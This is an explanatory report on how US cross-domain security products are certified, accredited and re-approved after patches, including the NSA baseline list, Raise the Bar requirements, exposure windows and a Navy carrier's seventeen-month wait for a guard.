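# Accreditation timelines and recertification lag for cross-domain security products

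## What is certified, what is accredited, and what a change undoes

A cross-domain solution is a product that controls the transfer of, or access to, information between networks at different security levels. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such products to connect, for example, a secret network to an unclassified one. In the United States, a laboratory must test each product before the government approves it for general use, and testers then examine it again at the sites that install it. Both tests apply to one fixed version. Developers often find flaws and issue patches, and each patch creates a new version that the laboratory has not tested and the approval does not yet cover.

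### Why join the networks at all

A government sorts its information by the harm a leak would do and keeps each level on its own network. American officials call such a network a security domain, meaning that it runs at a single level under a single authority's rules. The US military uses several, including NIPRnet for unclassified traffic, SIPRnet for secret traffic and JWICS for top-secret intelligence.

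Keeping these networks separate would be safest, but people on one constantly need information from another. An analyst on a top-secret network wants the weather forecast, or a pilot with a secret clearance needs a warning that came from a more sensitive source. Without a controlled connection, somebody carries the data across by hand, often on a freshly burned CD, as described in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025), an article from the agency that runs the US military's shared networks. This is slow and not especially safe. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Defense Department briefing, lists fewer spills and infections from removable media among the reasons to install a cross-domain solution.

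People did this work before computers did. Loughry's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems* (2014), compares the job to that of the wartime censor who cut the names of towns out of soldiers' letters. Later, an operator sat between two teletypewriters, read a message from one network and retyped it into the other, sometimes with changes. That lasted until the first Gulf War, when a large coalition needed to share information faster than anyone could type. Commanders bypassed the controls, and secrets spilled. That experience led to the first automated device, Radiant Mercury. Its testers were extremely careful because nobody had previously let a machine decide what to release.

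The simplest crossing is a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. It can be just a strand of optical fibre with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no path back. When it points from the low network to the high one, it lets information in and lets none out, whatever the software on either side does. But the receiver can't acknowledge anything, so the sender never learns whether a message arrived. Most internet connections depend on such acknowledgements, so vendors put a proxy on each side to stand in for the other, though Loughry points out that the result is not a true end-to-end connection.

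A guard is a cross-domain solution that inspects each message or file and passes, alters or blocks it by rule. It can work in both directions, and it can release information from the high network to the low one, which a diode pointed upward cannot. For example, a guard might remove a source's name from a report and let the rest through. Its safety therefore depends on software, including the operating system, the filters and the rules the site has loaded, all of which needs testing and eventually patching. A diode, excluding its proxies, has much less to patch. Adam makes the related point that building the crossing in hardware can substantially cut its long-term costs in weapon systems.

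Guards resemble firewalls, and people confuse the two. A firewall usually joins networks at the same level and lets approved traffic flow between them, whereas a guard joins networks at different levels, forwards no raw network traffic, and examines the content of the few kinds of message it accepts. Access products, the most numerous family in Adam's account, move no user files. They send a user's keystrokes and mouse movements down to the lower network and bring back a picture of the screen.

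### The US offices and the baseline list

The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the office that sets the security requirements for cross-domain solutions and oversees the programme that tests them, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The office formally replaced the Unified Cross Domain Services Management Office in February 2019, and earlier documents use the old name.

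The office's two most important instruments for a buyer are the baseline list, which is the US government's list of cross-domain solutions approved for use, and Raise the Bar, which is the NSA's strategy and accompanying design requirements for cross-domain products. Adam notes that the office revises those requirements every year to address new threats and newly found weaknesses. A product can therefore fall behind the standard even if it hasn't changed. The office also keeps a sunset list of products being phased out. A product may be added because a supplier has stopped supporting one of its parts, a newer version has replaced it, or someone has found a serious security problem.

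DoD Instruction 8540.01, *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), requires anyone in the Department of Defense who needs a crossing to meet the need from the baseline list. The first choice is a service that an agency already runs for many customers. If none fits, the user may share another unit's working installation or install a listed product locally. The next choice is to modify a listed product, and the last is to develop a new one. Using something that isn't on the list requires a letter of exception and a plan for replacing it.

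The instruction dates from May 2015 and received only administrative amendments in August 2017. It still refers to the predecessor of the NSA's current office, but the department has not withdrawn it. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, which lists current instructions under the department's newer name, still includes 8540.01 with its 2017 change, alongside entries as recent as September 2026. Top-secret intelligence networks follow separate policy from the Director of National Intelligence.

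### From the developer's tests to a live connection

When a military command wants to use a company's new guard, the developer tests it first, tracing each requirement through the design to the finished product. These tests establish that the guard does what its specification requires. They are weaker evidence that nobody can make it do something else, so a separate team repeats much of the work and penetration testers then try to break in. Adam tells programmes to expect that building a new product and getting it through this testing will take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars.

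The next step is certification, the testing and approval of one stated version of a product on stated hardware. In the US, this takes the form of the laboratory-based security assessment (LBSA), the government's test of a cross-domain solution before it is approved for general use. A certified laboratory checks the guard's security functions, and the NSA conducts or oversees the penetration testing. If the assessor is satisfied, the guard can go on the baseline list. The Department of Defense describes the laboratories as fee-for-service, working to the needs of its "components" (the armed services, commands and agencies), so the component that wants the product presumably pays. That component must also confirm in writing that it has the money to support the guard through its life. For a commercial product, the developer must either include that support in the price or quote for it separately.

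A command still needs permission to switch on a guard that is on the list. It has to make its case to a technical advisory board, which compares the alternatives and recommends one, and to a security accreditation working group, which makes the selection. An installer then goes to the site and writes the guard's rules with the owners of the data on each side, who often have separate networks because they don't trust one another.

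Once the guard is in place, accreditation can begin. Accreditation is the approval of one installation of a product at one site by the official who accepts the remaining risk. It rests on a site-based security assessment (SBSA), which tests the installed product where it will run. Earlier laboratory tests may have shown that the guard can block a forbidden file, but the SBSA has to show that the installed guard does so with the site's own rules and neighbouring systems on the network. The command's own authorizing official then accepts the risk to the command's system. After that, the working group, or a departmental risk committee above it, accepts the risk to everyone else and authorizes the connection. The component that asked for the guard remains responsible for completing this process and maintaining the guard afterwards, unless it has joined a shared service whose provider takes the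 lead.

Officials now usually call this step authorization. Loughry reports that the term changed partly because "accreditation" sounded final and tempted people to move accredited systems to other locations.

The connection authorization lasts up to three years, or less if the officials choose. The authorizing official reviews it annually, and an inspection team visits at least every three years. To renew it, the official must state that the site still needs the guard and that its security settings have not changed. Adam lists "annual re-accreditation" and "routine patching" among the duties that follow approval. The two could conflict, because regular patching changes what the official is supposed to certify as unchanged.

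Loughry argues that much of the expense in this sequence adds no security. Every crossing has at least two data owners, each may have its own approving official, and each official may order a new round of tests. The same contractors often then repeat nearly the same procedures. This repetition checks one protection several times, but officials treat it as defence in depth, which means layering different protections. The argument is fairly persuasive, though Loughry worked from the records of Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, and developers have good reason to find testing excessive. The Department of Defense seems to have accepted part of the argument. Its instruction, issued some months after the thesis, directs testers to reuse earlier results and to test only the controls that a new location calls into question. Loughry had found agencies slow to accept one another's tests, and a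 written rule is only modest evidence that they have become quicker.

### What a patch does to a certificate

A certificate covers only the evaluated configuration, which is an exact combination of software version, patch level, settings and hardware. Strictly speaking, any other configuration is a different product, but in practice certifiers treat minor and major changes differently. According to Loughry, a developer may get a minor change accepted with extensive documentation, while a major change, such as a new feature or a move to a new operating system or type of hardware, invalidates the certificate immediately.

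In a hypothetical case, version 3.1 of a guard runs on release 8 of an operating system, on a specific server model. The operating system's supplier announces a flaw in a network driver and publishes a fix. Much of what follows can depend on details that have little to do with the flaw.

The guard's developer may have removed that driver years ago, when cutting the operating system down to the parts the guard uses. In that case the guard doesn't have the flaw, so nobody installs the fix, the evaluated configuration doesn't change, and the certificate stands. Somebody should record why the fix wasn't needed, but there is nothing to test.

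Suppose instead that the driver is present and the fix, still within release 8, replaces only the driver. The guard then needs a change review, which is shorter and examines only what has changed since the last approved version. Adam calls the laboratory form of this a delta assessment. If the review turns up a problem and the developer corrects it, the laboratory checks the correction too. The site must get approval before installing the fix, as the Department of Defense requires for any change to a device in operation.

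The situation is worse when the supplier has stopped maintaining release 8 and offers the fix only in release 9. The same flaw may take only a few lines of code to repair, but the developer must now move the whole guard to a new operating system. According to Loughry, that voids the certificate, and the guard needs recertification. The Department of Defense's text requires less, since only the affected controls need retesting if a laboratory has already assessed the product. This may not help much here, because a guard relies on its operating system to keep the two sides apart, and changing it could affect most of what the laboratory originally tested.

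Under the instruction, the technical advisory board, not the developer, decides how much testing a modified product needs, and the working group settles disputes. The instruction requires a laboratory assessment for "significant" changes to security-relevant settings, so someone has to judge which changes are significant. A cautious board could therefore require more testing than a relaxed one for the same patch, and the wait could be much longer.

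While a fix awaits approval, the flawed version remains approved and keeps running. A site that installs the fix early runs safer software, but in a configuration that has not been approved. The Department of Defense requires immediate notification up the chain of command when a guard departs from its approved configuration, and the chain of command then decides whether to disconnect it.

### Three durations and the exposure window

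People who complain that approval "takes years" may have any of three different durations in mind.

Time to first approval runs from when a developer or user starts seeking approval to when a new product may operate. Adam's figure of two to five years is often the nearest available, but it overstates the wait for approval because it includes designing and building the product. A user who takes a product from the baseline list skips most of this process and waits mainly for the site's approval. For an urgent operational need, the Department of Defense can grant an interim authorization within 24 to 48 hours, with the full decision to follow. This speeds up permission to connect but not the laboratory work.

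Recertification lag is the time from when a fix or new version exists to when it is approved for use in the certified product. It depends on which route the change takes and how soon a laboratory is free. The central office schedules the laboratories according to the components' priorities, so a patch for a guard that few people use could wait behind more urgent work. A product can have a long first approval and a short recertification lag, or the reverse, so figures for one are poor evidence about the other.

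The validity period is how long an approval lasts if nothing changes, at most three years for a US defence connection. It is the easiest of these numbers to find and probably the least informative about patching. The software can be changed during that period, but the approval depends on nobody making security-relevant changes without permission, so it may not last the full term.

For security the quantity to watch is the exposure window, the time a known flaw stays open:

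exposure window = recertification lag + time to install the fix

Suppose the supplier in the invented case publishes its fix on 1 March, the officials approve it for the guard on 1 June, and the last site installs it on 15 June. The recertification lag is 92 days, installation takes 14, and the exposure window is 106 days. Hiring more installers could save at most two weeks. The exposure window starts when the fix is published, so it excludes any earlier period when the flaw was known but had no fix, which users of uncertified software also face. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the flaw is. An exposure of 106 days may be tolerable for a bug that only a trusted administrator can reach, but far too long for one that an attacker can trigger with a crafted file from the low side.

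People who want to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are interested in the same products because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A lab can keep its weights on a closed network, but requests, answers and software updates still have to cross the boundary. A diode or guard could limit what leaves. It is much less clear whether an approval tied to one fixed version can suit a lab that constantly changes its systems.

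## An aircraft carrier's wait of almost seventeen months for a new guard

In 2007 the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt entered Norfolk Naval Shipyard in Virginia for a nine-month refit. Contractors were due to install a new guard between the ship's battle-management computers and its other networks, which ranged from compartmented intelligence down to unclassified and foreign sources. The Navy wanted faster throughput and replacements for hardware and software that had gone out of maintenance. According to Loughry, the guard wasn't ready. The ship stayed in port as long as it could, then sailed without a fully working common operational picture, the shared display of where forces are. Months later the Navy flew an installer, a trainer and a team of testers to the ship at sea.

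The carrier waited almost seventeen months for the guard, mostly during certification testing of a new version of the guard's software. Yet the installation was supposed to be the simplest kind, with familiar equipment and well-tested connections.

Loughry's thesis appears to be the only public source for the delay. It follows two formal evaluations in detail but covers the ship's case in only a few pages and some footnotes, and it gives no dates for the start or end of the seventeen months. If the count starts with the refit, the guard arrived about eight months after the ship left the yard, which is consistent with the account. The total includes the time needed to write the new version and get it to the ship, so it isn't all recertification lag. If testing took "most" of the total, meaning more than half, it lasted at least eight and a half months.

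Loughry's account also calls for caution. He worked as a programmer for a guard developer, and he relied mainly on notes and memory because security rules banned recording devices. The thesis describes the ship as "partly blind in wartime", which is stronger than its earlier statement that the display was not fully operational. It is unclear whether the old guard kept running during the wait. If it did, the ship was relying on software that nobody maintained, so the delay harmed security as well as speed.

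### Why the developer couldn't buy another computer

The guard ran on Trusted Solaris 8, a version of Sun Microsystems' Unix operating system that labels files and programs by sensitivity and keeps the levels apart. US policy required national-security systems to use products evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security testing, or an equivalent. The edition that met this requirement was called 4/01, after its month and year.

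The British government's Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG) had certified that edition in June 2002. According to CESG's *Common Criteria Certification Report No. P170* (2004), the testers used three Sun models and two ordinary PCs, and accepted one more Sun model as equivalent. The report advises customers to install only the evaluated configuration. Loughry writes that by the time the Navy needed its guard, all the approved hardware had gone out of production and Sun no longer sold it.

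Sun did sell newer machines, but the 4/01 edition wouldn't run on them. Their UltraSPARC III processors were a new revision with copper wiring instead of aluminium, and its microcode, the processor's built-in low-level instructions, was incompatible with the old revision's. Customers using ordinary Solaris could install patches that solved the problem, but the certificate for 4/01 didn't cover the patches. Sun also issued a later edition of Trusted Solaris, HW 12/02, which supported the same hardware as the ordinary Solaris of that date, according to documentation from Oracle, which later bought Sun.

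The developer briefly considered buying used machines of the approved models, but rejected the idea because nobody could establish where the machines had been or who might have tampered with them. The only remaining option was to change the operating system, which under the US rules of the time meant recertifying the whole guard. The developer had to produce a new version outside its normal release schedule, and the ship had to wait while testers examined it.

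Sun and the British certifiers had repaired part of this chain before the refit. CESG's *Common Criteria Maintenance Report MR1* (2006) extended the certified status of Trusted Solaris 8 to a later edition, 2/04, and to many newer machines with UltraSPARC III processors. For this change review, Sun analysed every change, retested the system and argued that each change was minor, and CESG agreed. Even so, the extension came two years and eight months after July 2003, the date on Sun's analysis of the HW 12/02 edition. The certifiers may not have caused much of that delay, since Sun dated its summary of the analyses 30 October 2005, about five months before the approval.

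A certified edition for newer machines existed in March 2006, but the ship still had no guard in 2007. Loughry's footnotes don't mention the extension or name the operating system the developer moved to. One possible explanation is that the guard's own approval still applied only to the older edition, but the evidence is thin.

In that case, the developer could start recertifying the guard only after Sun had finished with the operating system. Even a change the British certifiers considered minor sent the guard back for testing.

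CESG's documents also differ from the thesis on two details. Loughry writes that the Canadian government certified Trusted Solaris 8, but the certificate was British. CESG also states that none of the newer machines required any change to the Trusted Solaris code, which is hard to reconcile with an edition that wouldn't run on them. Both statements could be true if the necessary changes were in the ordinary Solaris underneath, where the thesis places the patches.

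### Computers that go off sale before the testing ends

Loughry describes the ship's case as routine. General-purpose computers had life cycles of six to eighteen months, because chipmakers kept moving to new manufacturing processes and computer makers had to follow. A Common Criteria evaluation of an operating system always took more than a year.

Trusted Solaris 8 was already in certification testing in November 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Sun releases Trusted Solaris 8* (2000), and it was certified in June 2002, about nineteen months later. A computer that went on sale in November 2000 and was sold for eighteen months would have gone off sale about a month before the certification. A guard developer would then still have had to get the guard itself certified.

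Sun's organization made this worse. It built hardware in California and developed Trusted Solaris in Britain, and Loughry reports that the two divisions didn't talk to each other and fell out of sync for nearly a year. Sun released new computers that couldn't run the certified operating system and immediately stopped making the old ones.

The guard's developer still had contracts to fulfil, so it looked for old machines. Supply-chain security ruled out most second-hand sources, since a previous owner could have altered the hardware. With the Navy's help, the developer took computers that were in use on ships at sea, whose history it could trace. This happened three times between 1998 and 2006, with the Sun Ultra 5, Blade 150 and Blade 2000. CESG added the Blade 2000 in March 2006, so the developer was looking for used ones no later than the year they gained certified status.

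Testers have a good reason not to let developers substitute any similar computer, even though that would be easier, because an attacker can exploit the hardware too. Loughry gives the example of a remote-management feature on some Sun machines, which amounted to an extra network connection. Sun assured the developer that nobody could use it to extract data, but the developer disabled or physically removed it anyway, at the risk of losing Sun's service contract. A replacement computer might have come with a similar feature that nobody had noticed.

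### What sites relied on instead of patches

Sites with classified guards were used to running old, unmaintained machines without current security patches, according to Loughry. Some patches for ordinary Solaris didn't apply to the certified edition at all. Others might have worked, but installing them would have taken the system outside its evaluated configuration. Installation could add further delay, because someone might have to travel to a war zone and interrupt important communications for hours.

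Instead of patches, the sites relied on physical security, relatively isolated networks, intrusion detection and screening routers, which filter traffic before it reaches the guard. Loughry writes that security officers and accreditors "tell themselves" these measures partly compensate.

CESG lists dozens of flaws that Sun fixed between the 4/01 and 2/04 editions, and these offer a rough way to check this. One let an empty, undersized network packet crash the machine, and others affected remote login services. A well-configured router could probably block most such attacks, and a locked room would stop attackers who needed to use the keyboard.

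Other flaws are harder to protect against. One let programs communicate across sensitivity labels, which Trusted Solaris exists to prevent. Another could restore an archived file under the wrong label, and a few let an attacker take full control of the machine or insert code into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A router can't do much once hostile code is running on the guard. It also has to let through the messages the guard is there to inspect, and one of those could carry the attack. Isolation doesn't help much either, because a guard is designed to connect to a less trusted network.

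Many of these flaws may not have mattered to a guard. Some were in mail or desktop programs that a developer could have removed. In the guard that Loughry worked on, the application and the operating system also enforced each security function separately, as far as possible. This is useful protection against a mislabelled file, because the application may still catch it, but much weaker protection against an attacker who controls the kernel, because the application depends on the kernel.

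CESG had evaluated the 4/01 edition for a "non-hostile" environment, where the main concern was accidental or casual attempts to get around security, so the certificate gave little assurance against determined attackers. The guard went through its own penetration testing, but that couldn't account for flaws discovered later. CESG told customers to check regularly for new vulnerabilities and patches but also advised them to install only the evaluated configuration, so a site that found a serious flaw had to decide which advice to follow.

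The substitutes probably reduced the number of ways in and kept out casual intruders. They would have done much less against a skilled attacker who could send files to the guard from the low side. There is little public evidence either way, because a break-in through a classified guard would probably be classified too.

### What was peculiar to Sun and what would recur

Some of the causes of this delay were specific to the period. One company made both the computers and the certified operating system, its divisions failed to coordinate, and a change in chip manufacturing broke compatibility at a bad time. Sun later made it easier to add hardware. Oracle's *Solaris 10 5/08 Evaluated Hardware List* (2009) marks new platforms that Sun had added to the list for an existing release. But listed machines still went out of production. Oracle's *Solaris 10 5/09 Common Criteria Evaluated Hardware List*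 (2009), from September of that year, marks models that Sun had already discontinued.

The same freeze can happen to any certified product that depends on another company's hardware or software, if the supplier replaces that component faster than testers can approve the replacement. For example, running a guard in a virtual machine would make it less dependent on a particular server, but the certificate would then depend on the virtualization software, which also needs patches. Loughry points to a similar problem in hospitals, where makers of medical devices that run on Windows reportedly discourage customers from installing unapproved security patches, for fear of having to get the device approved again.

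A developer can prepare for part of this by buying spare computers while they are still on sale. That would have avoided the searches aboard ships, but it wouldn't have produced any approved patches, and a larger stock of old machines might have led everyone to delay the move to a newer operating system. By 2007 the guard's developer had run short of approved hardware three times, so another shortage was foreseeable. Starting the move earlier might have shortened the Roosevelt's wait considerably, but a government programme office controlled the budget, so the developer may not have been free to do so.

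## The US laboratory assessment under the Raise the Bar requirements

US rules now require some planning for the problem that delayed the Roosevelt's guard. Before a product can join the baseline list, the Department of Defense wants an outline of how the developer will supply patches and upgrades. It also wants assurance, as far as possible, that the hardware and operating system will stay supported for the product's life, and a plan for parts that unexpectedly become obsolete. This might spare developers from having to search ships for old computers, but replacement parts still need testing and now have to meet stricter requirements.

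Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for secure equipment, dates the first publication of the Raise the Bar requirements to 2018. In January 2022 a White House memorandum ordered every agency with a cross-domain solution on a national security system to report its progress towards meeting them and any funding shortage that stood in the way. Officials presumably expected some installed products to still fall short four years after publication.

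### What the requirements change in a design

Raise the Bar covers the products that protect US classified information and those that American companies sell for export.

One of the most important Raise the Bar requirements is hardware separation, which means putting the functions that face each network on physically separate hardware. *Should the U.S. Navy Adopt a True Multi-Level Security Environment?* (Mannix, 2020), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that from 2021 a system without it could no longer connect to a high-threat network. This is a network where a highly skilled attacker, such as a foreign state, is known or suspected to be at work. The kernel flaws in Trusted Solaris show why separation matters. If one computer handles both networks, an attacker who takes over its kernel may reach both. Separate hardware should leave a further barrier.

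The requirements also limit the choice of architecture. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed a guard that inspects and transfers files between several networks at once. According to AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*, this guard's design is one of a limited number that Raise the Bar accepts. A company whose design is not among them may therefore have to rebuild its product before a laboratory will test it.

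Some companies may decide that the market is too small to justify the cost of rebuilding. In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, Owl Cyber Defense, a vendor of diodes and guards, expected the change to affect cost, performance and operating procedures, and some competitors to leave the market. Owl still called the change positive, perhaps because it intended to stay.

### From design documents to the baseline list

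Each US agency has a support office that deals with the NSA on cross-domain matters. When a programme needs a cross-domain connection and no product on the baseline list is suitable, this office brings together the developer, the future user, the authorizing official and the NSA's office to agree on the type of product, the schedule and the resources. *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, an undated document from the vendor Owl Cyber Defense, gives the fullest public account of the steps that follow.

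The developer then writes detailed design documents that map the product to the general federal security controls, the extra controls for cross-domain solutions, and Raise the Bar. Owl says this is typically the longest phase because the specifications may go through many rounds of revision. At the end of the phase, the NSA's office reviews the design and, if satisfied, assigns the product to a certified laboratory with suitable experience.

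Testing may still be some way off, because the device might be unfinished or the sponsor might have approved the money but not yet paid it. Adam divides the laboratory-based security assessment into five phases, and testing comes only in the fourth. The first three are the request, scheduling and funding, and planning, when the testers review the documents, write a test plan and visit the developer. The developer then installs the product at the laboratory and trains the testers to use it. According to Owl, the official test schedule starts only after a final readiness review.

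A full assessment covers every feature, whether or not the first customer plans to use it, with most attention on whatever is new or changed. A command that only wants to send weather reports to a higher-classification network may have to wait while testers examine functions it will never switch on. The assessment includes those functions because the baseline list serves the whole government, and the next buyer may use them.

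Testers score the product against a set of risk criteria, including the results of penetration testing, and produce a technical risk rating rather than a simple pass or fail. Officials weigh this rating together with the risks from the data and from the partner at the other end of the connection. An official could therefore be satisfied with a rating for a connection between two American networks but worried by the same rating for a connection to a foreign partner's network. According to Owl's guide, a new risk model was expected to replace the criteria soon, so the scoring may have changed since.

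When testers find a serious problem, the developer must fix it before the product can move on to site testing. Testing and repair can repeat several times. The Department of Defense allows less serious findings to remain open if the system's owner documents a plan and schedule for dealing with them. Adam calls the retest of repairs a regression assessment. Owl says the purpose of a regression assessment is to check that the laboratory assessment hasn't damaged the product. Adam's account seems more reliable because it comes from a Defense Department official and fits the usual meaning of the term.

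After the laboratory briefs the vendor and the agencies on its findings, the product can go on the baseline list, though not immediately. Intelligence Community News' *Owl Cyber Defense XD Vision earns NCDSMO certification* reported on XD Vision, which lets users work across several networks. Owl announced on 7 May 2025 that XD Vision had passed and that the company expected it to join the list "in the coming weeks". Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* also describes the product as certified and awaiting listing.

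The public can't look up when a product was listed. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) tells Army organizations to request only products that the NSA's office has approved, and directs them to a copy of the list on SIPRnet, a network for information classified Secret. The public therefore learns about listings mainly from the companies that sell the products.

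### The test at the site

A listed guard needs permission to connect before anyone can test it in place, so officials issue an interim authorization only for the site-based security assessment. The testers check that the installers configured the guard correctly and that the surrounding network provides the protection the guard depends on. They may also bring in a red team, a group that imitates attackers, to look for unknown weaknesses.

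The name is slightly misleading, because some of this testing can happen elsewhere. Adam includes depots and staging sites where technicians configure guards before fitting them to a weapon system or sending them out. Testing at such a site would presumably have helped the Navy, which had to fly testers to the Roosevelt at sea.

For equipment such as vehicles, the Department of Defense can authorize many identical copies together. The owner must show that the hardware, software, settings, data types and filters all match, for example by cloning one master disk. Officials set a maximum number of copies and revalidate them every year. This saves a great deal of repeated work but complicates patching, because the authorization depends on the copies matching, and they no longer match if a patch has reached only half the fleet. The owner would need to agree in advance how to manage the changeover.

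The amount of review also depends on the network. Mannix found that special access programmes, which have tighter controls than ordinary secret work, appeared to go through fewer rounds of board review. Local installations on ordinary military networks may require an additional step. The department prefers shared services, so the *DISN Connection Process Guide* (2020) from DISA, the agency that runs those networks, includes a process for reviewing exemption requests.

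### Which release applies, and what a new one does to old products

According to Mannix, the rule in 2020 was that the year a product entered the laboratory determined which versions of Raise the Bar it could use. A product entering in 2023 could use the 2020, 2021 or 2022 version, or the 2023 version if it was available, but not the 2019 version. The NSA's office recommended using the newest.

This window gives developers a fairly stable target. A developer who began designing to the 2020 release in January 2020 had until the end of 2023, almost four years, to reach the laboratory. By Adam's estimate, a new product takes at least two to five years to build, so a slow project would have had to revise its design before testers would accept it. A product could also be some way behind the latest requirements by the time it passed. One that entered in December 2023 under the 2020 release and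 spent nine months in testing would have finished in September 2024.

If the rule has not changed, a product entering the laboratory in 2026 must meet the 2023 release or a later one. But it is unclear whether the NSA has kept to annual releases. In October 2024 Adam was still citing the 2021 release, in a version dated July 2022. At least some of the slides had been updated, because they cited a newer edition of the military connection guide than Adam's February slides did. The 2021 release may therefore still have been the latest. Under the 2020 rule, products entering the laboratory in 2024 could still have used it, but those entering from 2025 would have needed a newer one.

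The NSA keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a government network, so the public can't confirm which release applies in 2026. A developer with a government sponsor can presumably find out, but anyone else who wanted to build to the current standard would have trouble identifying it.

A new release of the requirements seems to affect products already on the list by setting deadlines. Mannix describes requirements that limit how long each technology can be deployed and so force old designs out, at least on paper. Under the hardware-separation rule, for example, a software guard that was acceptable on a high-threat network in 2020 could become unacceptable there in 2021, even if its code had not changed.

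The Department of Defense's instruction is older than Raise the Bar and doesn't give failure to meet a newer release as a reason for putting a product on the sunset list. Users must replace a listed product within a period they agree on with the officials who accept the risk. A user who needs longer must ask for an exception at least a year before the sunset date, or as soon as the need becomes clear.

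Owl tells owners of approved products to expect new requirements. It says that meeting them usually means keeping the software up to date, unless there is a major shift like the one Raise the Bar caused. So a product could go for years with only small updates and then need a redesign.

### Published times and costs

Few public figures exist, and they measure different things. Companies often announce that a product has passed but have little reason to announce when testing began. Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl’s XD Bridge ST™ Achieves National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office* (2025), a press release of 20 November, reports that a guard with a built-in data diode had finished its laboratory assessment and was on the baseline list. It gives no start date, so the length of the assessment is unknown. The finishing date is also uncertain, because the release describes the guard as already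 in use by government agencies. ExecutiveBiz reports that Everfox's MESA platform is on the list too, but the listing does not show how long its assessment took.

| Figure | What it covers | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2–5 years, and a cost "in the millions of dollars" | Building a new cross-domain solution, with no separate figure for the laboratory | Adam, a defence official | February 2024 |
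| 6–9 months | The laboratory assessment itself | Owl Cyber Defense, a vendor | Undated |
| "Months or years" | The whole process of assessment and authorization | Owl Cyber Defense, a vendor | Undated |
| "Months" | The laboratory assessment of X-ARBITOR | AFRL, its government developer | Undated |
| "In the coming weeks" from 7 May 2025 | XD Vision's expected wait between certification and listing | Intelligence Community News, reporting a vendor's announcement | May 2025 |
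| Complete by 20 November 2025 | XD Bridge ST's laboratory assessment and listing, with no starting date | Owl Cyber Defense, a vendor | November 2025 |
| 24–48 hours | Interim permission to connect for an urgent need, without the laboratory work | Department of Defense | 2015, amended 2017 |

Owl's figure of six to nine months is the most useful for estimating recertification lag, though it is a general statement by a company that also sells advice on the process. The figure is at least plausible. Loughry's thesis includes a guard whose certification took ten months in 2009 and 2010, under older rules, and AFRL, which doesn't sell such advice, also gives a timescale of months.

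If Owl is right, a new version that needs a full assessment will wait at least six months, and probably much longer, because that figure excludes the time spent on design documents, waiting for a laboratory and waiting for listing. The whole process could take a developer a year even if the test takes six months.

Costs are even harder to determine. Adam's "millions" refers to building a product, and neither Adam nor Owl gives the laboratory's fee. Owl says that a sponsoring agency or military branch often pays it. A small vendor with a good product may therefore depend on finding a government customer willing to pay for the test, and any delay in that customer's budget will delay the product.

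### What happens when the maker issues a patch

All patches for a cross-domain solution come from its vendor, according to Adam. When the supplier of the underlying operating system publishes a fix, the vendor has to adapt it, test it with the guard and send it for approval before a site can use it. The recertification lag includes this work, so a slow vendor could leave a site exposed even if the officials acted immediately.

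It is hard to establish how much testing the patch then needs. According to one of Adam's slides, changes to a cross-domain solution must go through the laboratory assessment process. Read literally, that includes even corrected typing errors. The Department of Defense's instruction is narrower. It requires a laboratory assessment for a new technology, a significant change to security-relevant settings, a new filter (the part of a guard that checks one kind of content), or a change that requires a new "target of evaluation", the formal definition of what the testers examined. Adding support for a new image format to a guard would therefore probably require a laboratory assessment, while correcting a label on an administrator's screen probably would not.

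Many security patches fall between those two cases. Suppose a developer finds that a malformed image can crash a filter, and fixes it by changing ten lines of code. The filter isn't new and its settings haven't changed. But the fix changes the code that decides what data may cross, so a mistake could let forbidden data through. The technical advisory board would have to decide whether to ask for a full assessment, a change review or something less. Even if the laboratory doesn't need to see the patch, the site needs approval before installing it.

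There may be lighter routes for such cases. Adam's list of tests includes "developer conducted testing", "ruleset testing" and the testing of single components in a guard's filter chain. The names suggest that a developer could test a small repair itself, or that a laboratory could examine one filter without retesting the whole guard. A separate NSA document on security assessment defines these tests, but is on Intelink with the rest of the library. The public can't tell which patches qualify, how long a change review usually takes, whether an urgent security fix can go ahead of other work, or whether an entry on the baseline list specifies the patch level.

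The available accounts of maintenance differ. Owl makes it sound routine, as a vendor might. Mannix writes that products handling several security levels at once need retesting every time they change. Both could be right if Owl means small fixes and Mannix means larger ones. Adam tells programmes to patch regularly for as long as the product is in use, and the Department of Defense says periodic reviews should check the current patch level. Officials could hardly expect this if every patch took nine months to approve, so small patches probably get through more quickly, although there is no public figure for how much more quickly.

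Even in a change review, some of the work doesn't shrink with the size of the change, and a ten-line repair might wait two months for two days of testing. If the patch goes to a laboratory, someone still has to schedule the testing, find the money and write a test plan. When two military organizations want the same laboratory at the same time, the dispute can go up to the Department of Defense's chief information officer.

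### What a failed guard would expose

A slow process may still be worth having if it prevents a bad enough failure. A cross-domain solution is an unusually attractive target because it connects to both networks. An attacker who controls one could copy secrets out, send malicious files in, or quietly change the messages that commanders rely on, so the damage may extend well beyond the files that normally cross. Because many sites use the same listed products, a flaw that the laboratory misses could be present at all of them.

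Mannix gives the example that the United States might want to share information with both Israel and Saudi Arabia. If the system connecting them failed to separate the data properly, each country could see the other's secrets, as well as American secrets that no foreigner is meant to see. Fixing the system afterward wouldn't undo the disclosure. The Department of Defense therefore treats even a guard that doesn't comply with its rules as an actual or potential compromise of the information it handles.

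Evidence also suggests that weaker rules let unsafe products through. Earlier national standards treated products that store information at several classification levels as a separate class. Mannix, citing the NSA's office, writes that this led to unsafe designs because the products didn't properly filter data when they changed its classification. Raise the Bar now makes these products meet the requirements for transfer products. The NSA is not a neutral judge of whether its own requirements were necessary, but the flaw is specific and the correction seems reasonable.

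Mannix nevertheless argues that the process is too slow. On ordinary military networks, the working group has to approve the documents after four separate steps. A system that covers several regions may also need several authorizing officials to agree. Mannix says this made it hard, for example, to update the algorithms promptly and consistently in Project Maven, a military AI programme. Mannix warns that a technology may be nearly obsolete or due for another update by the time officials approve it.

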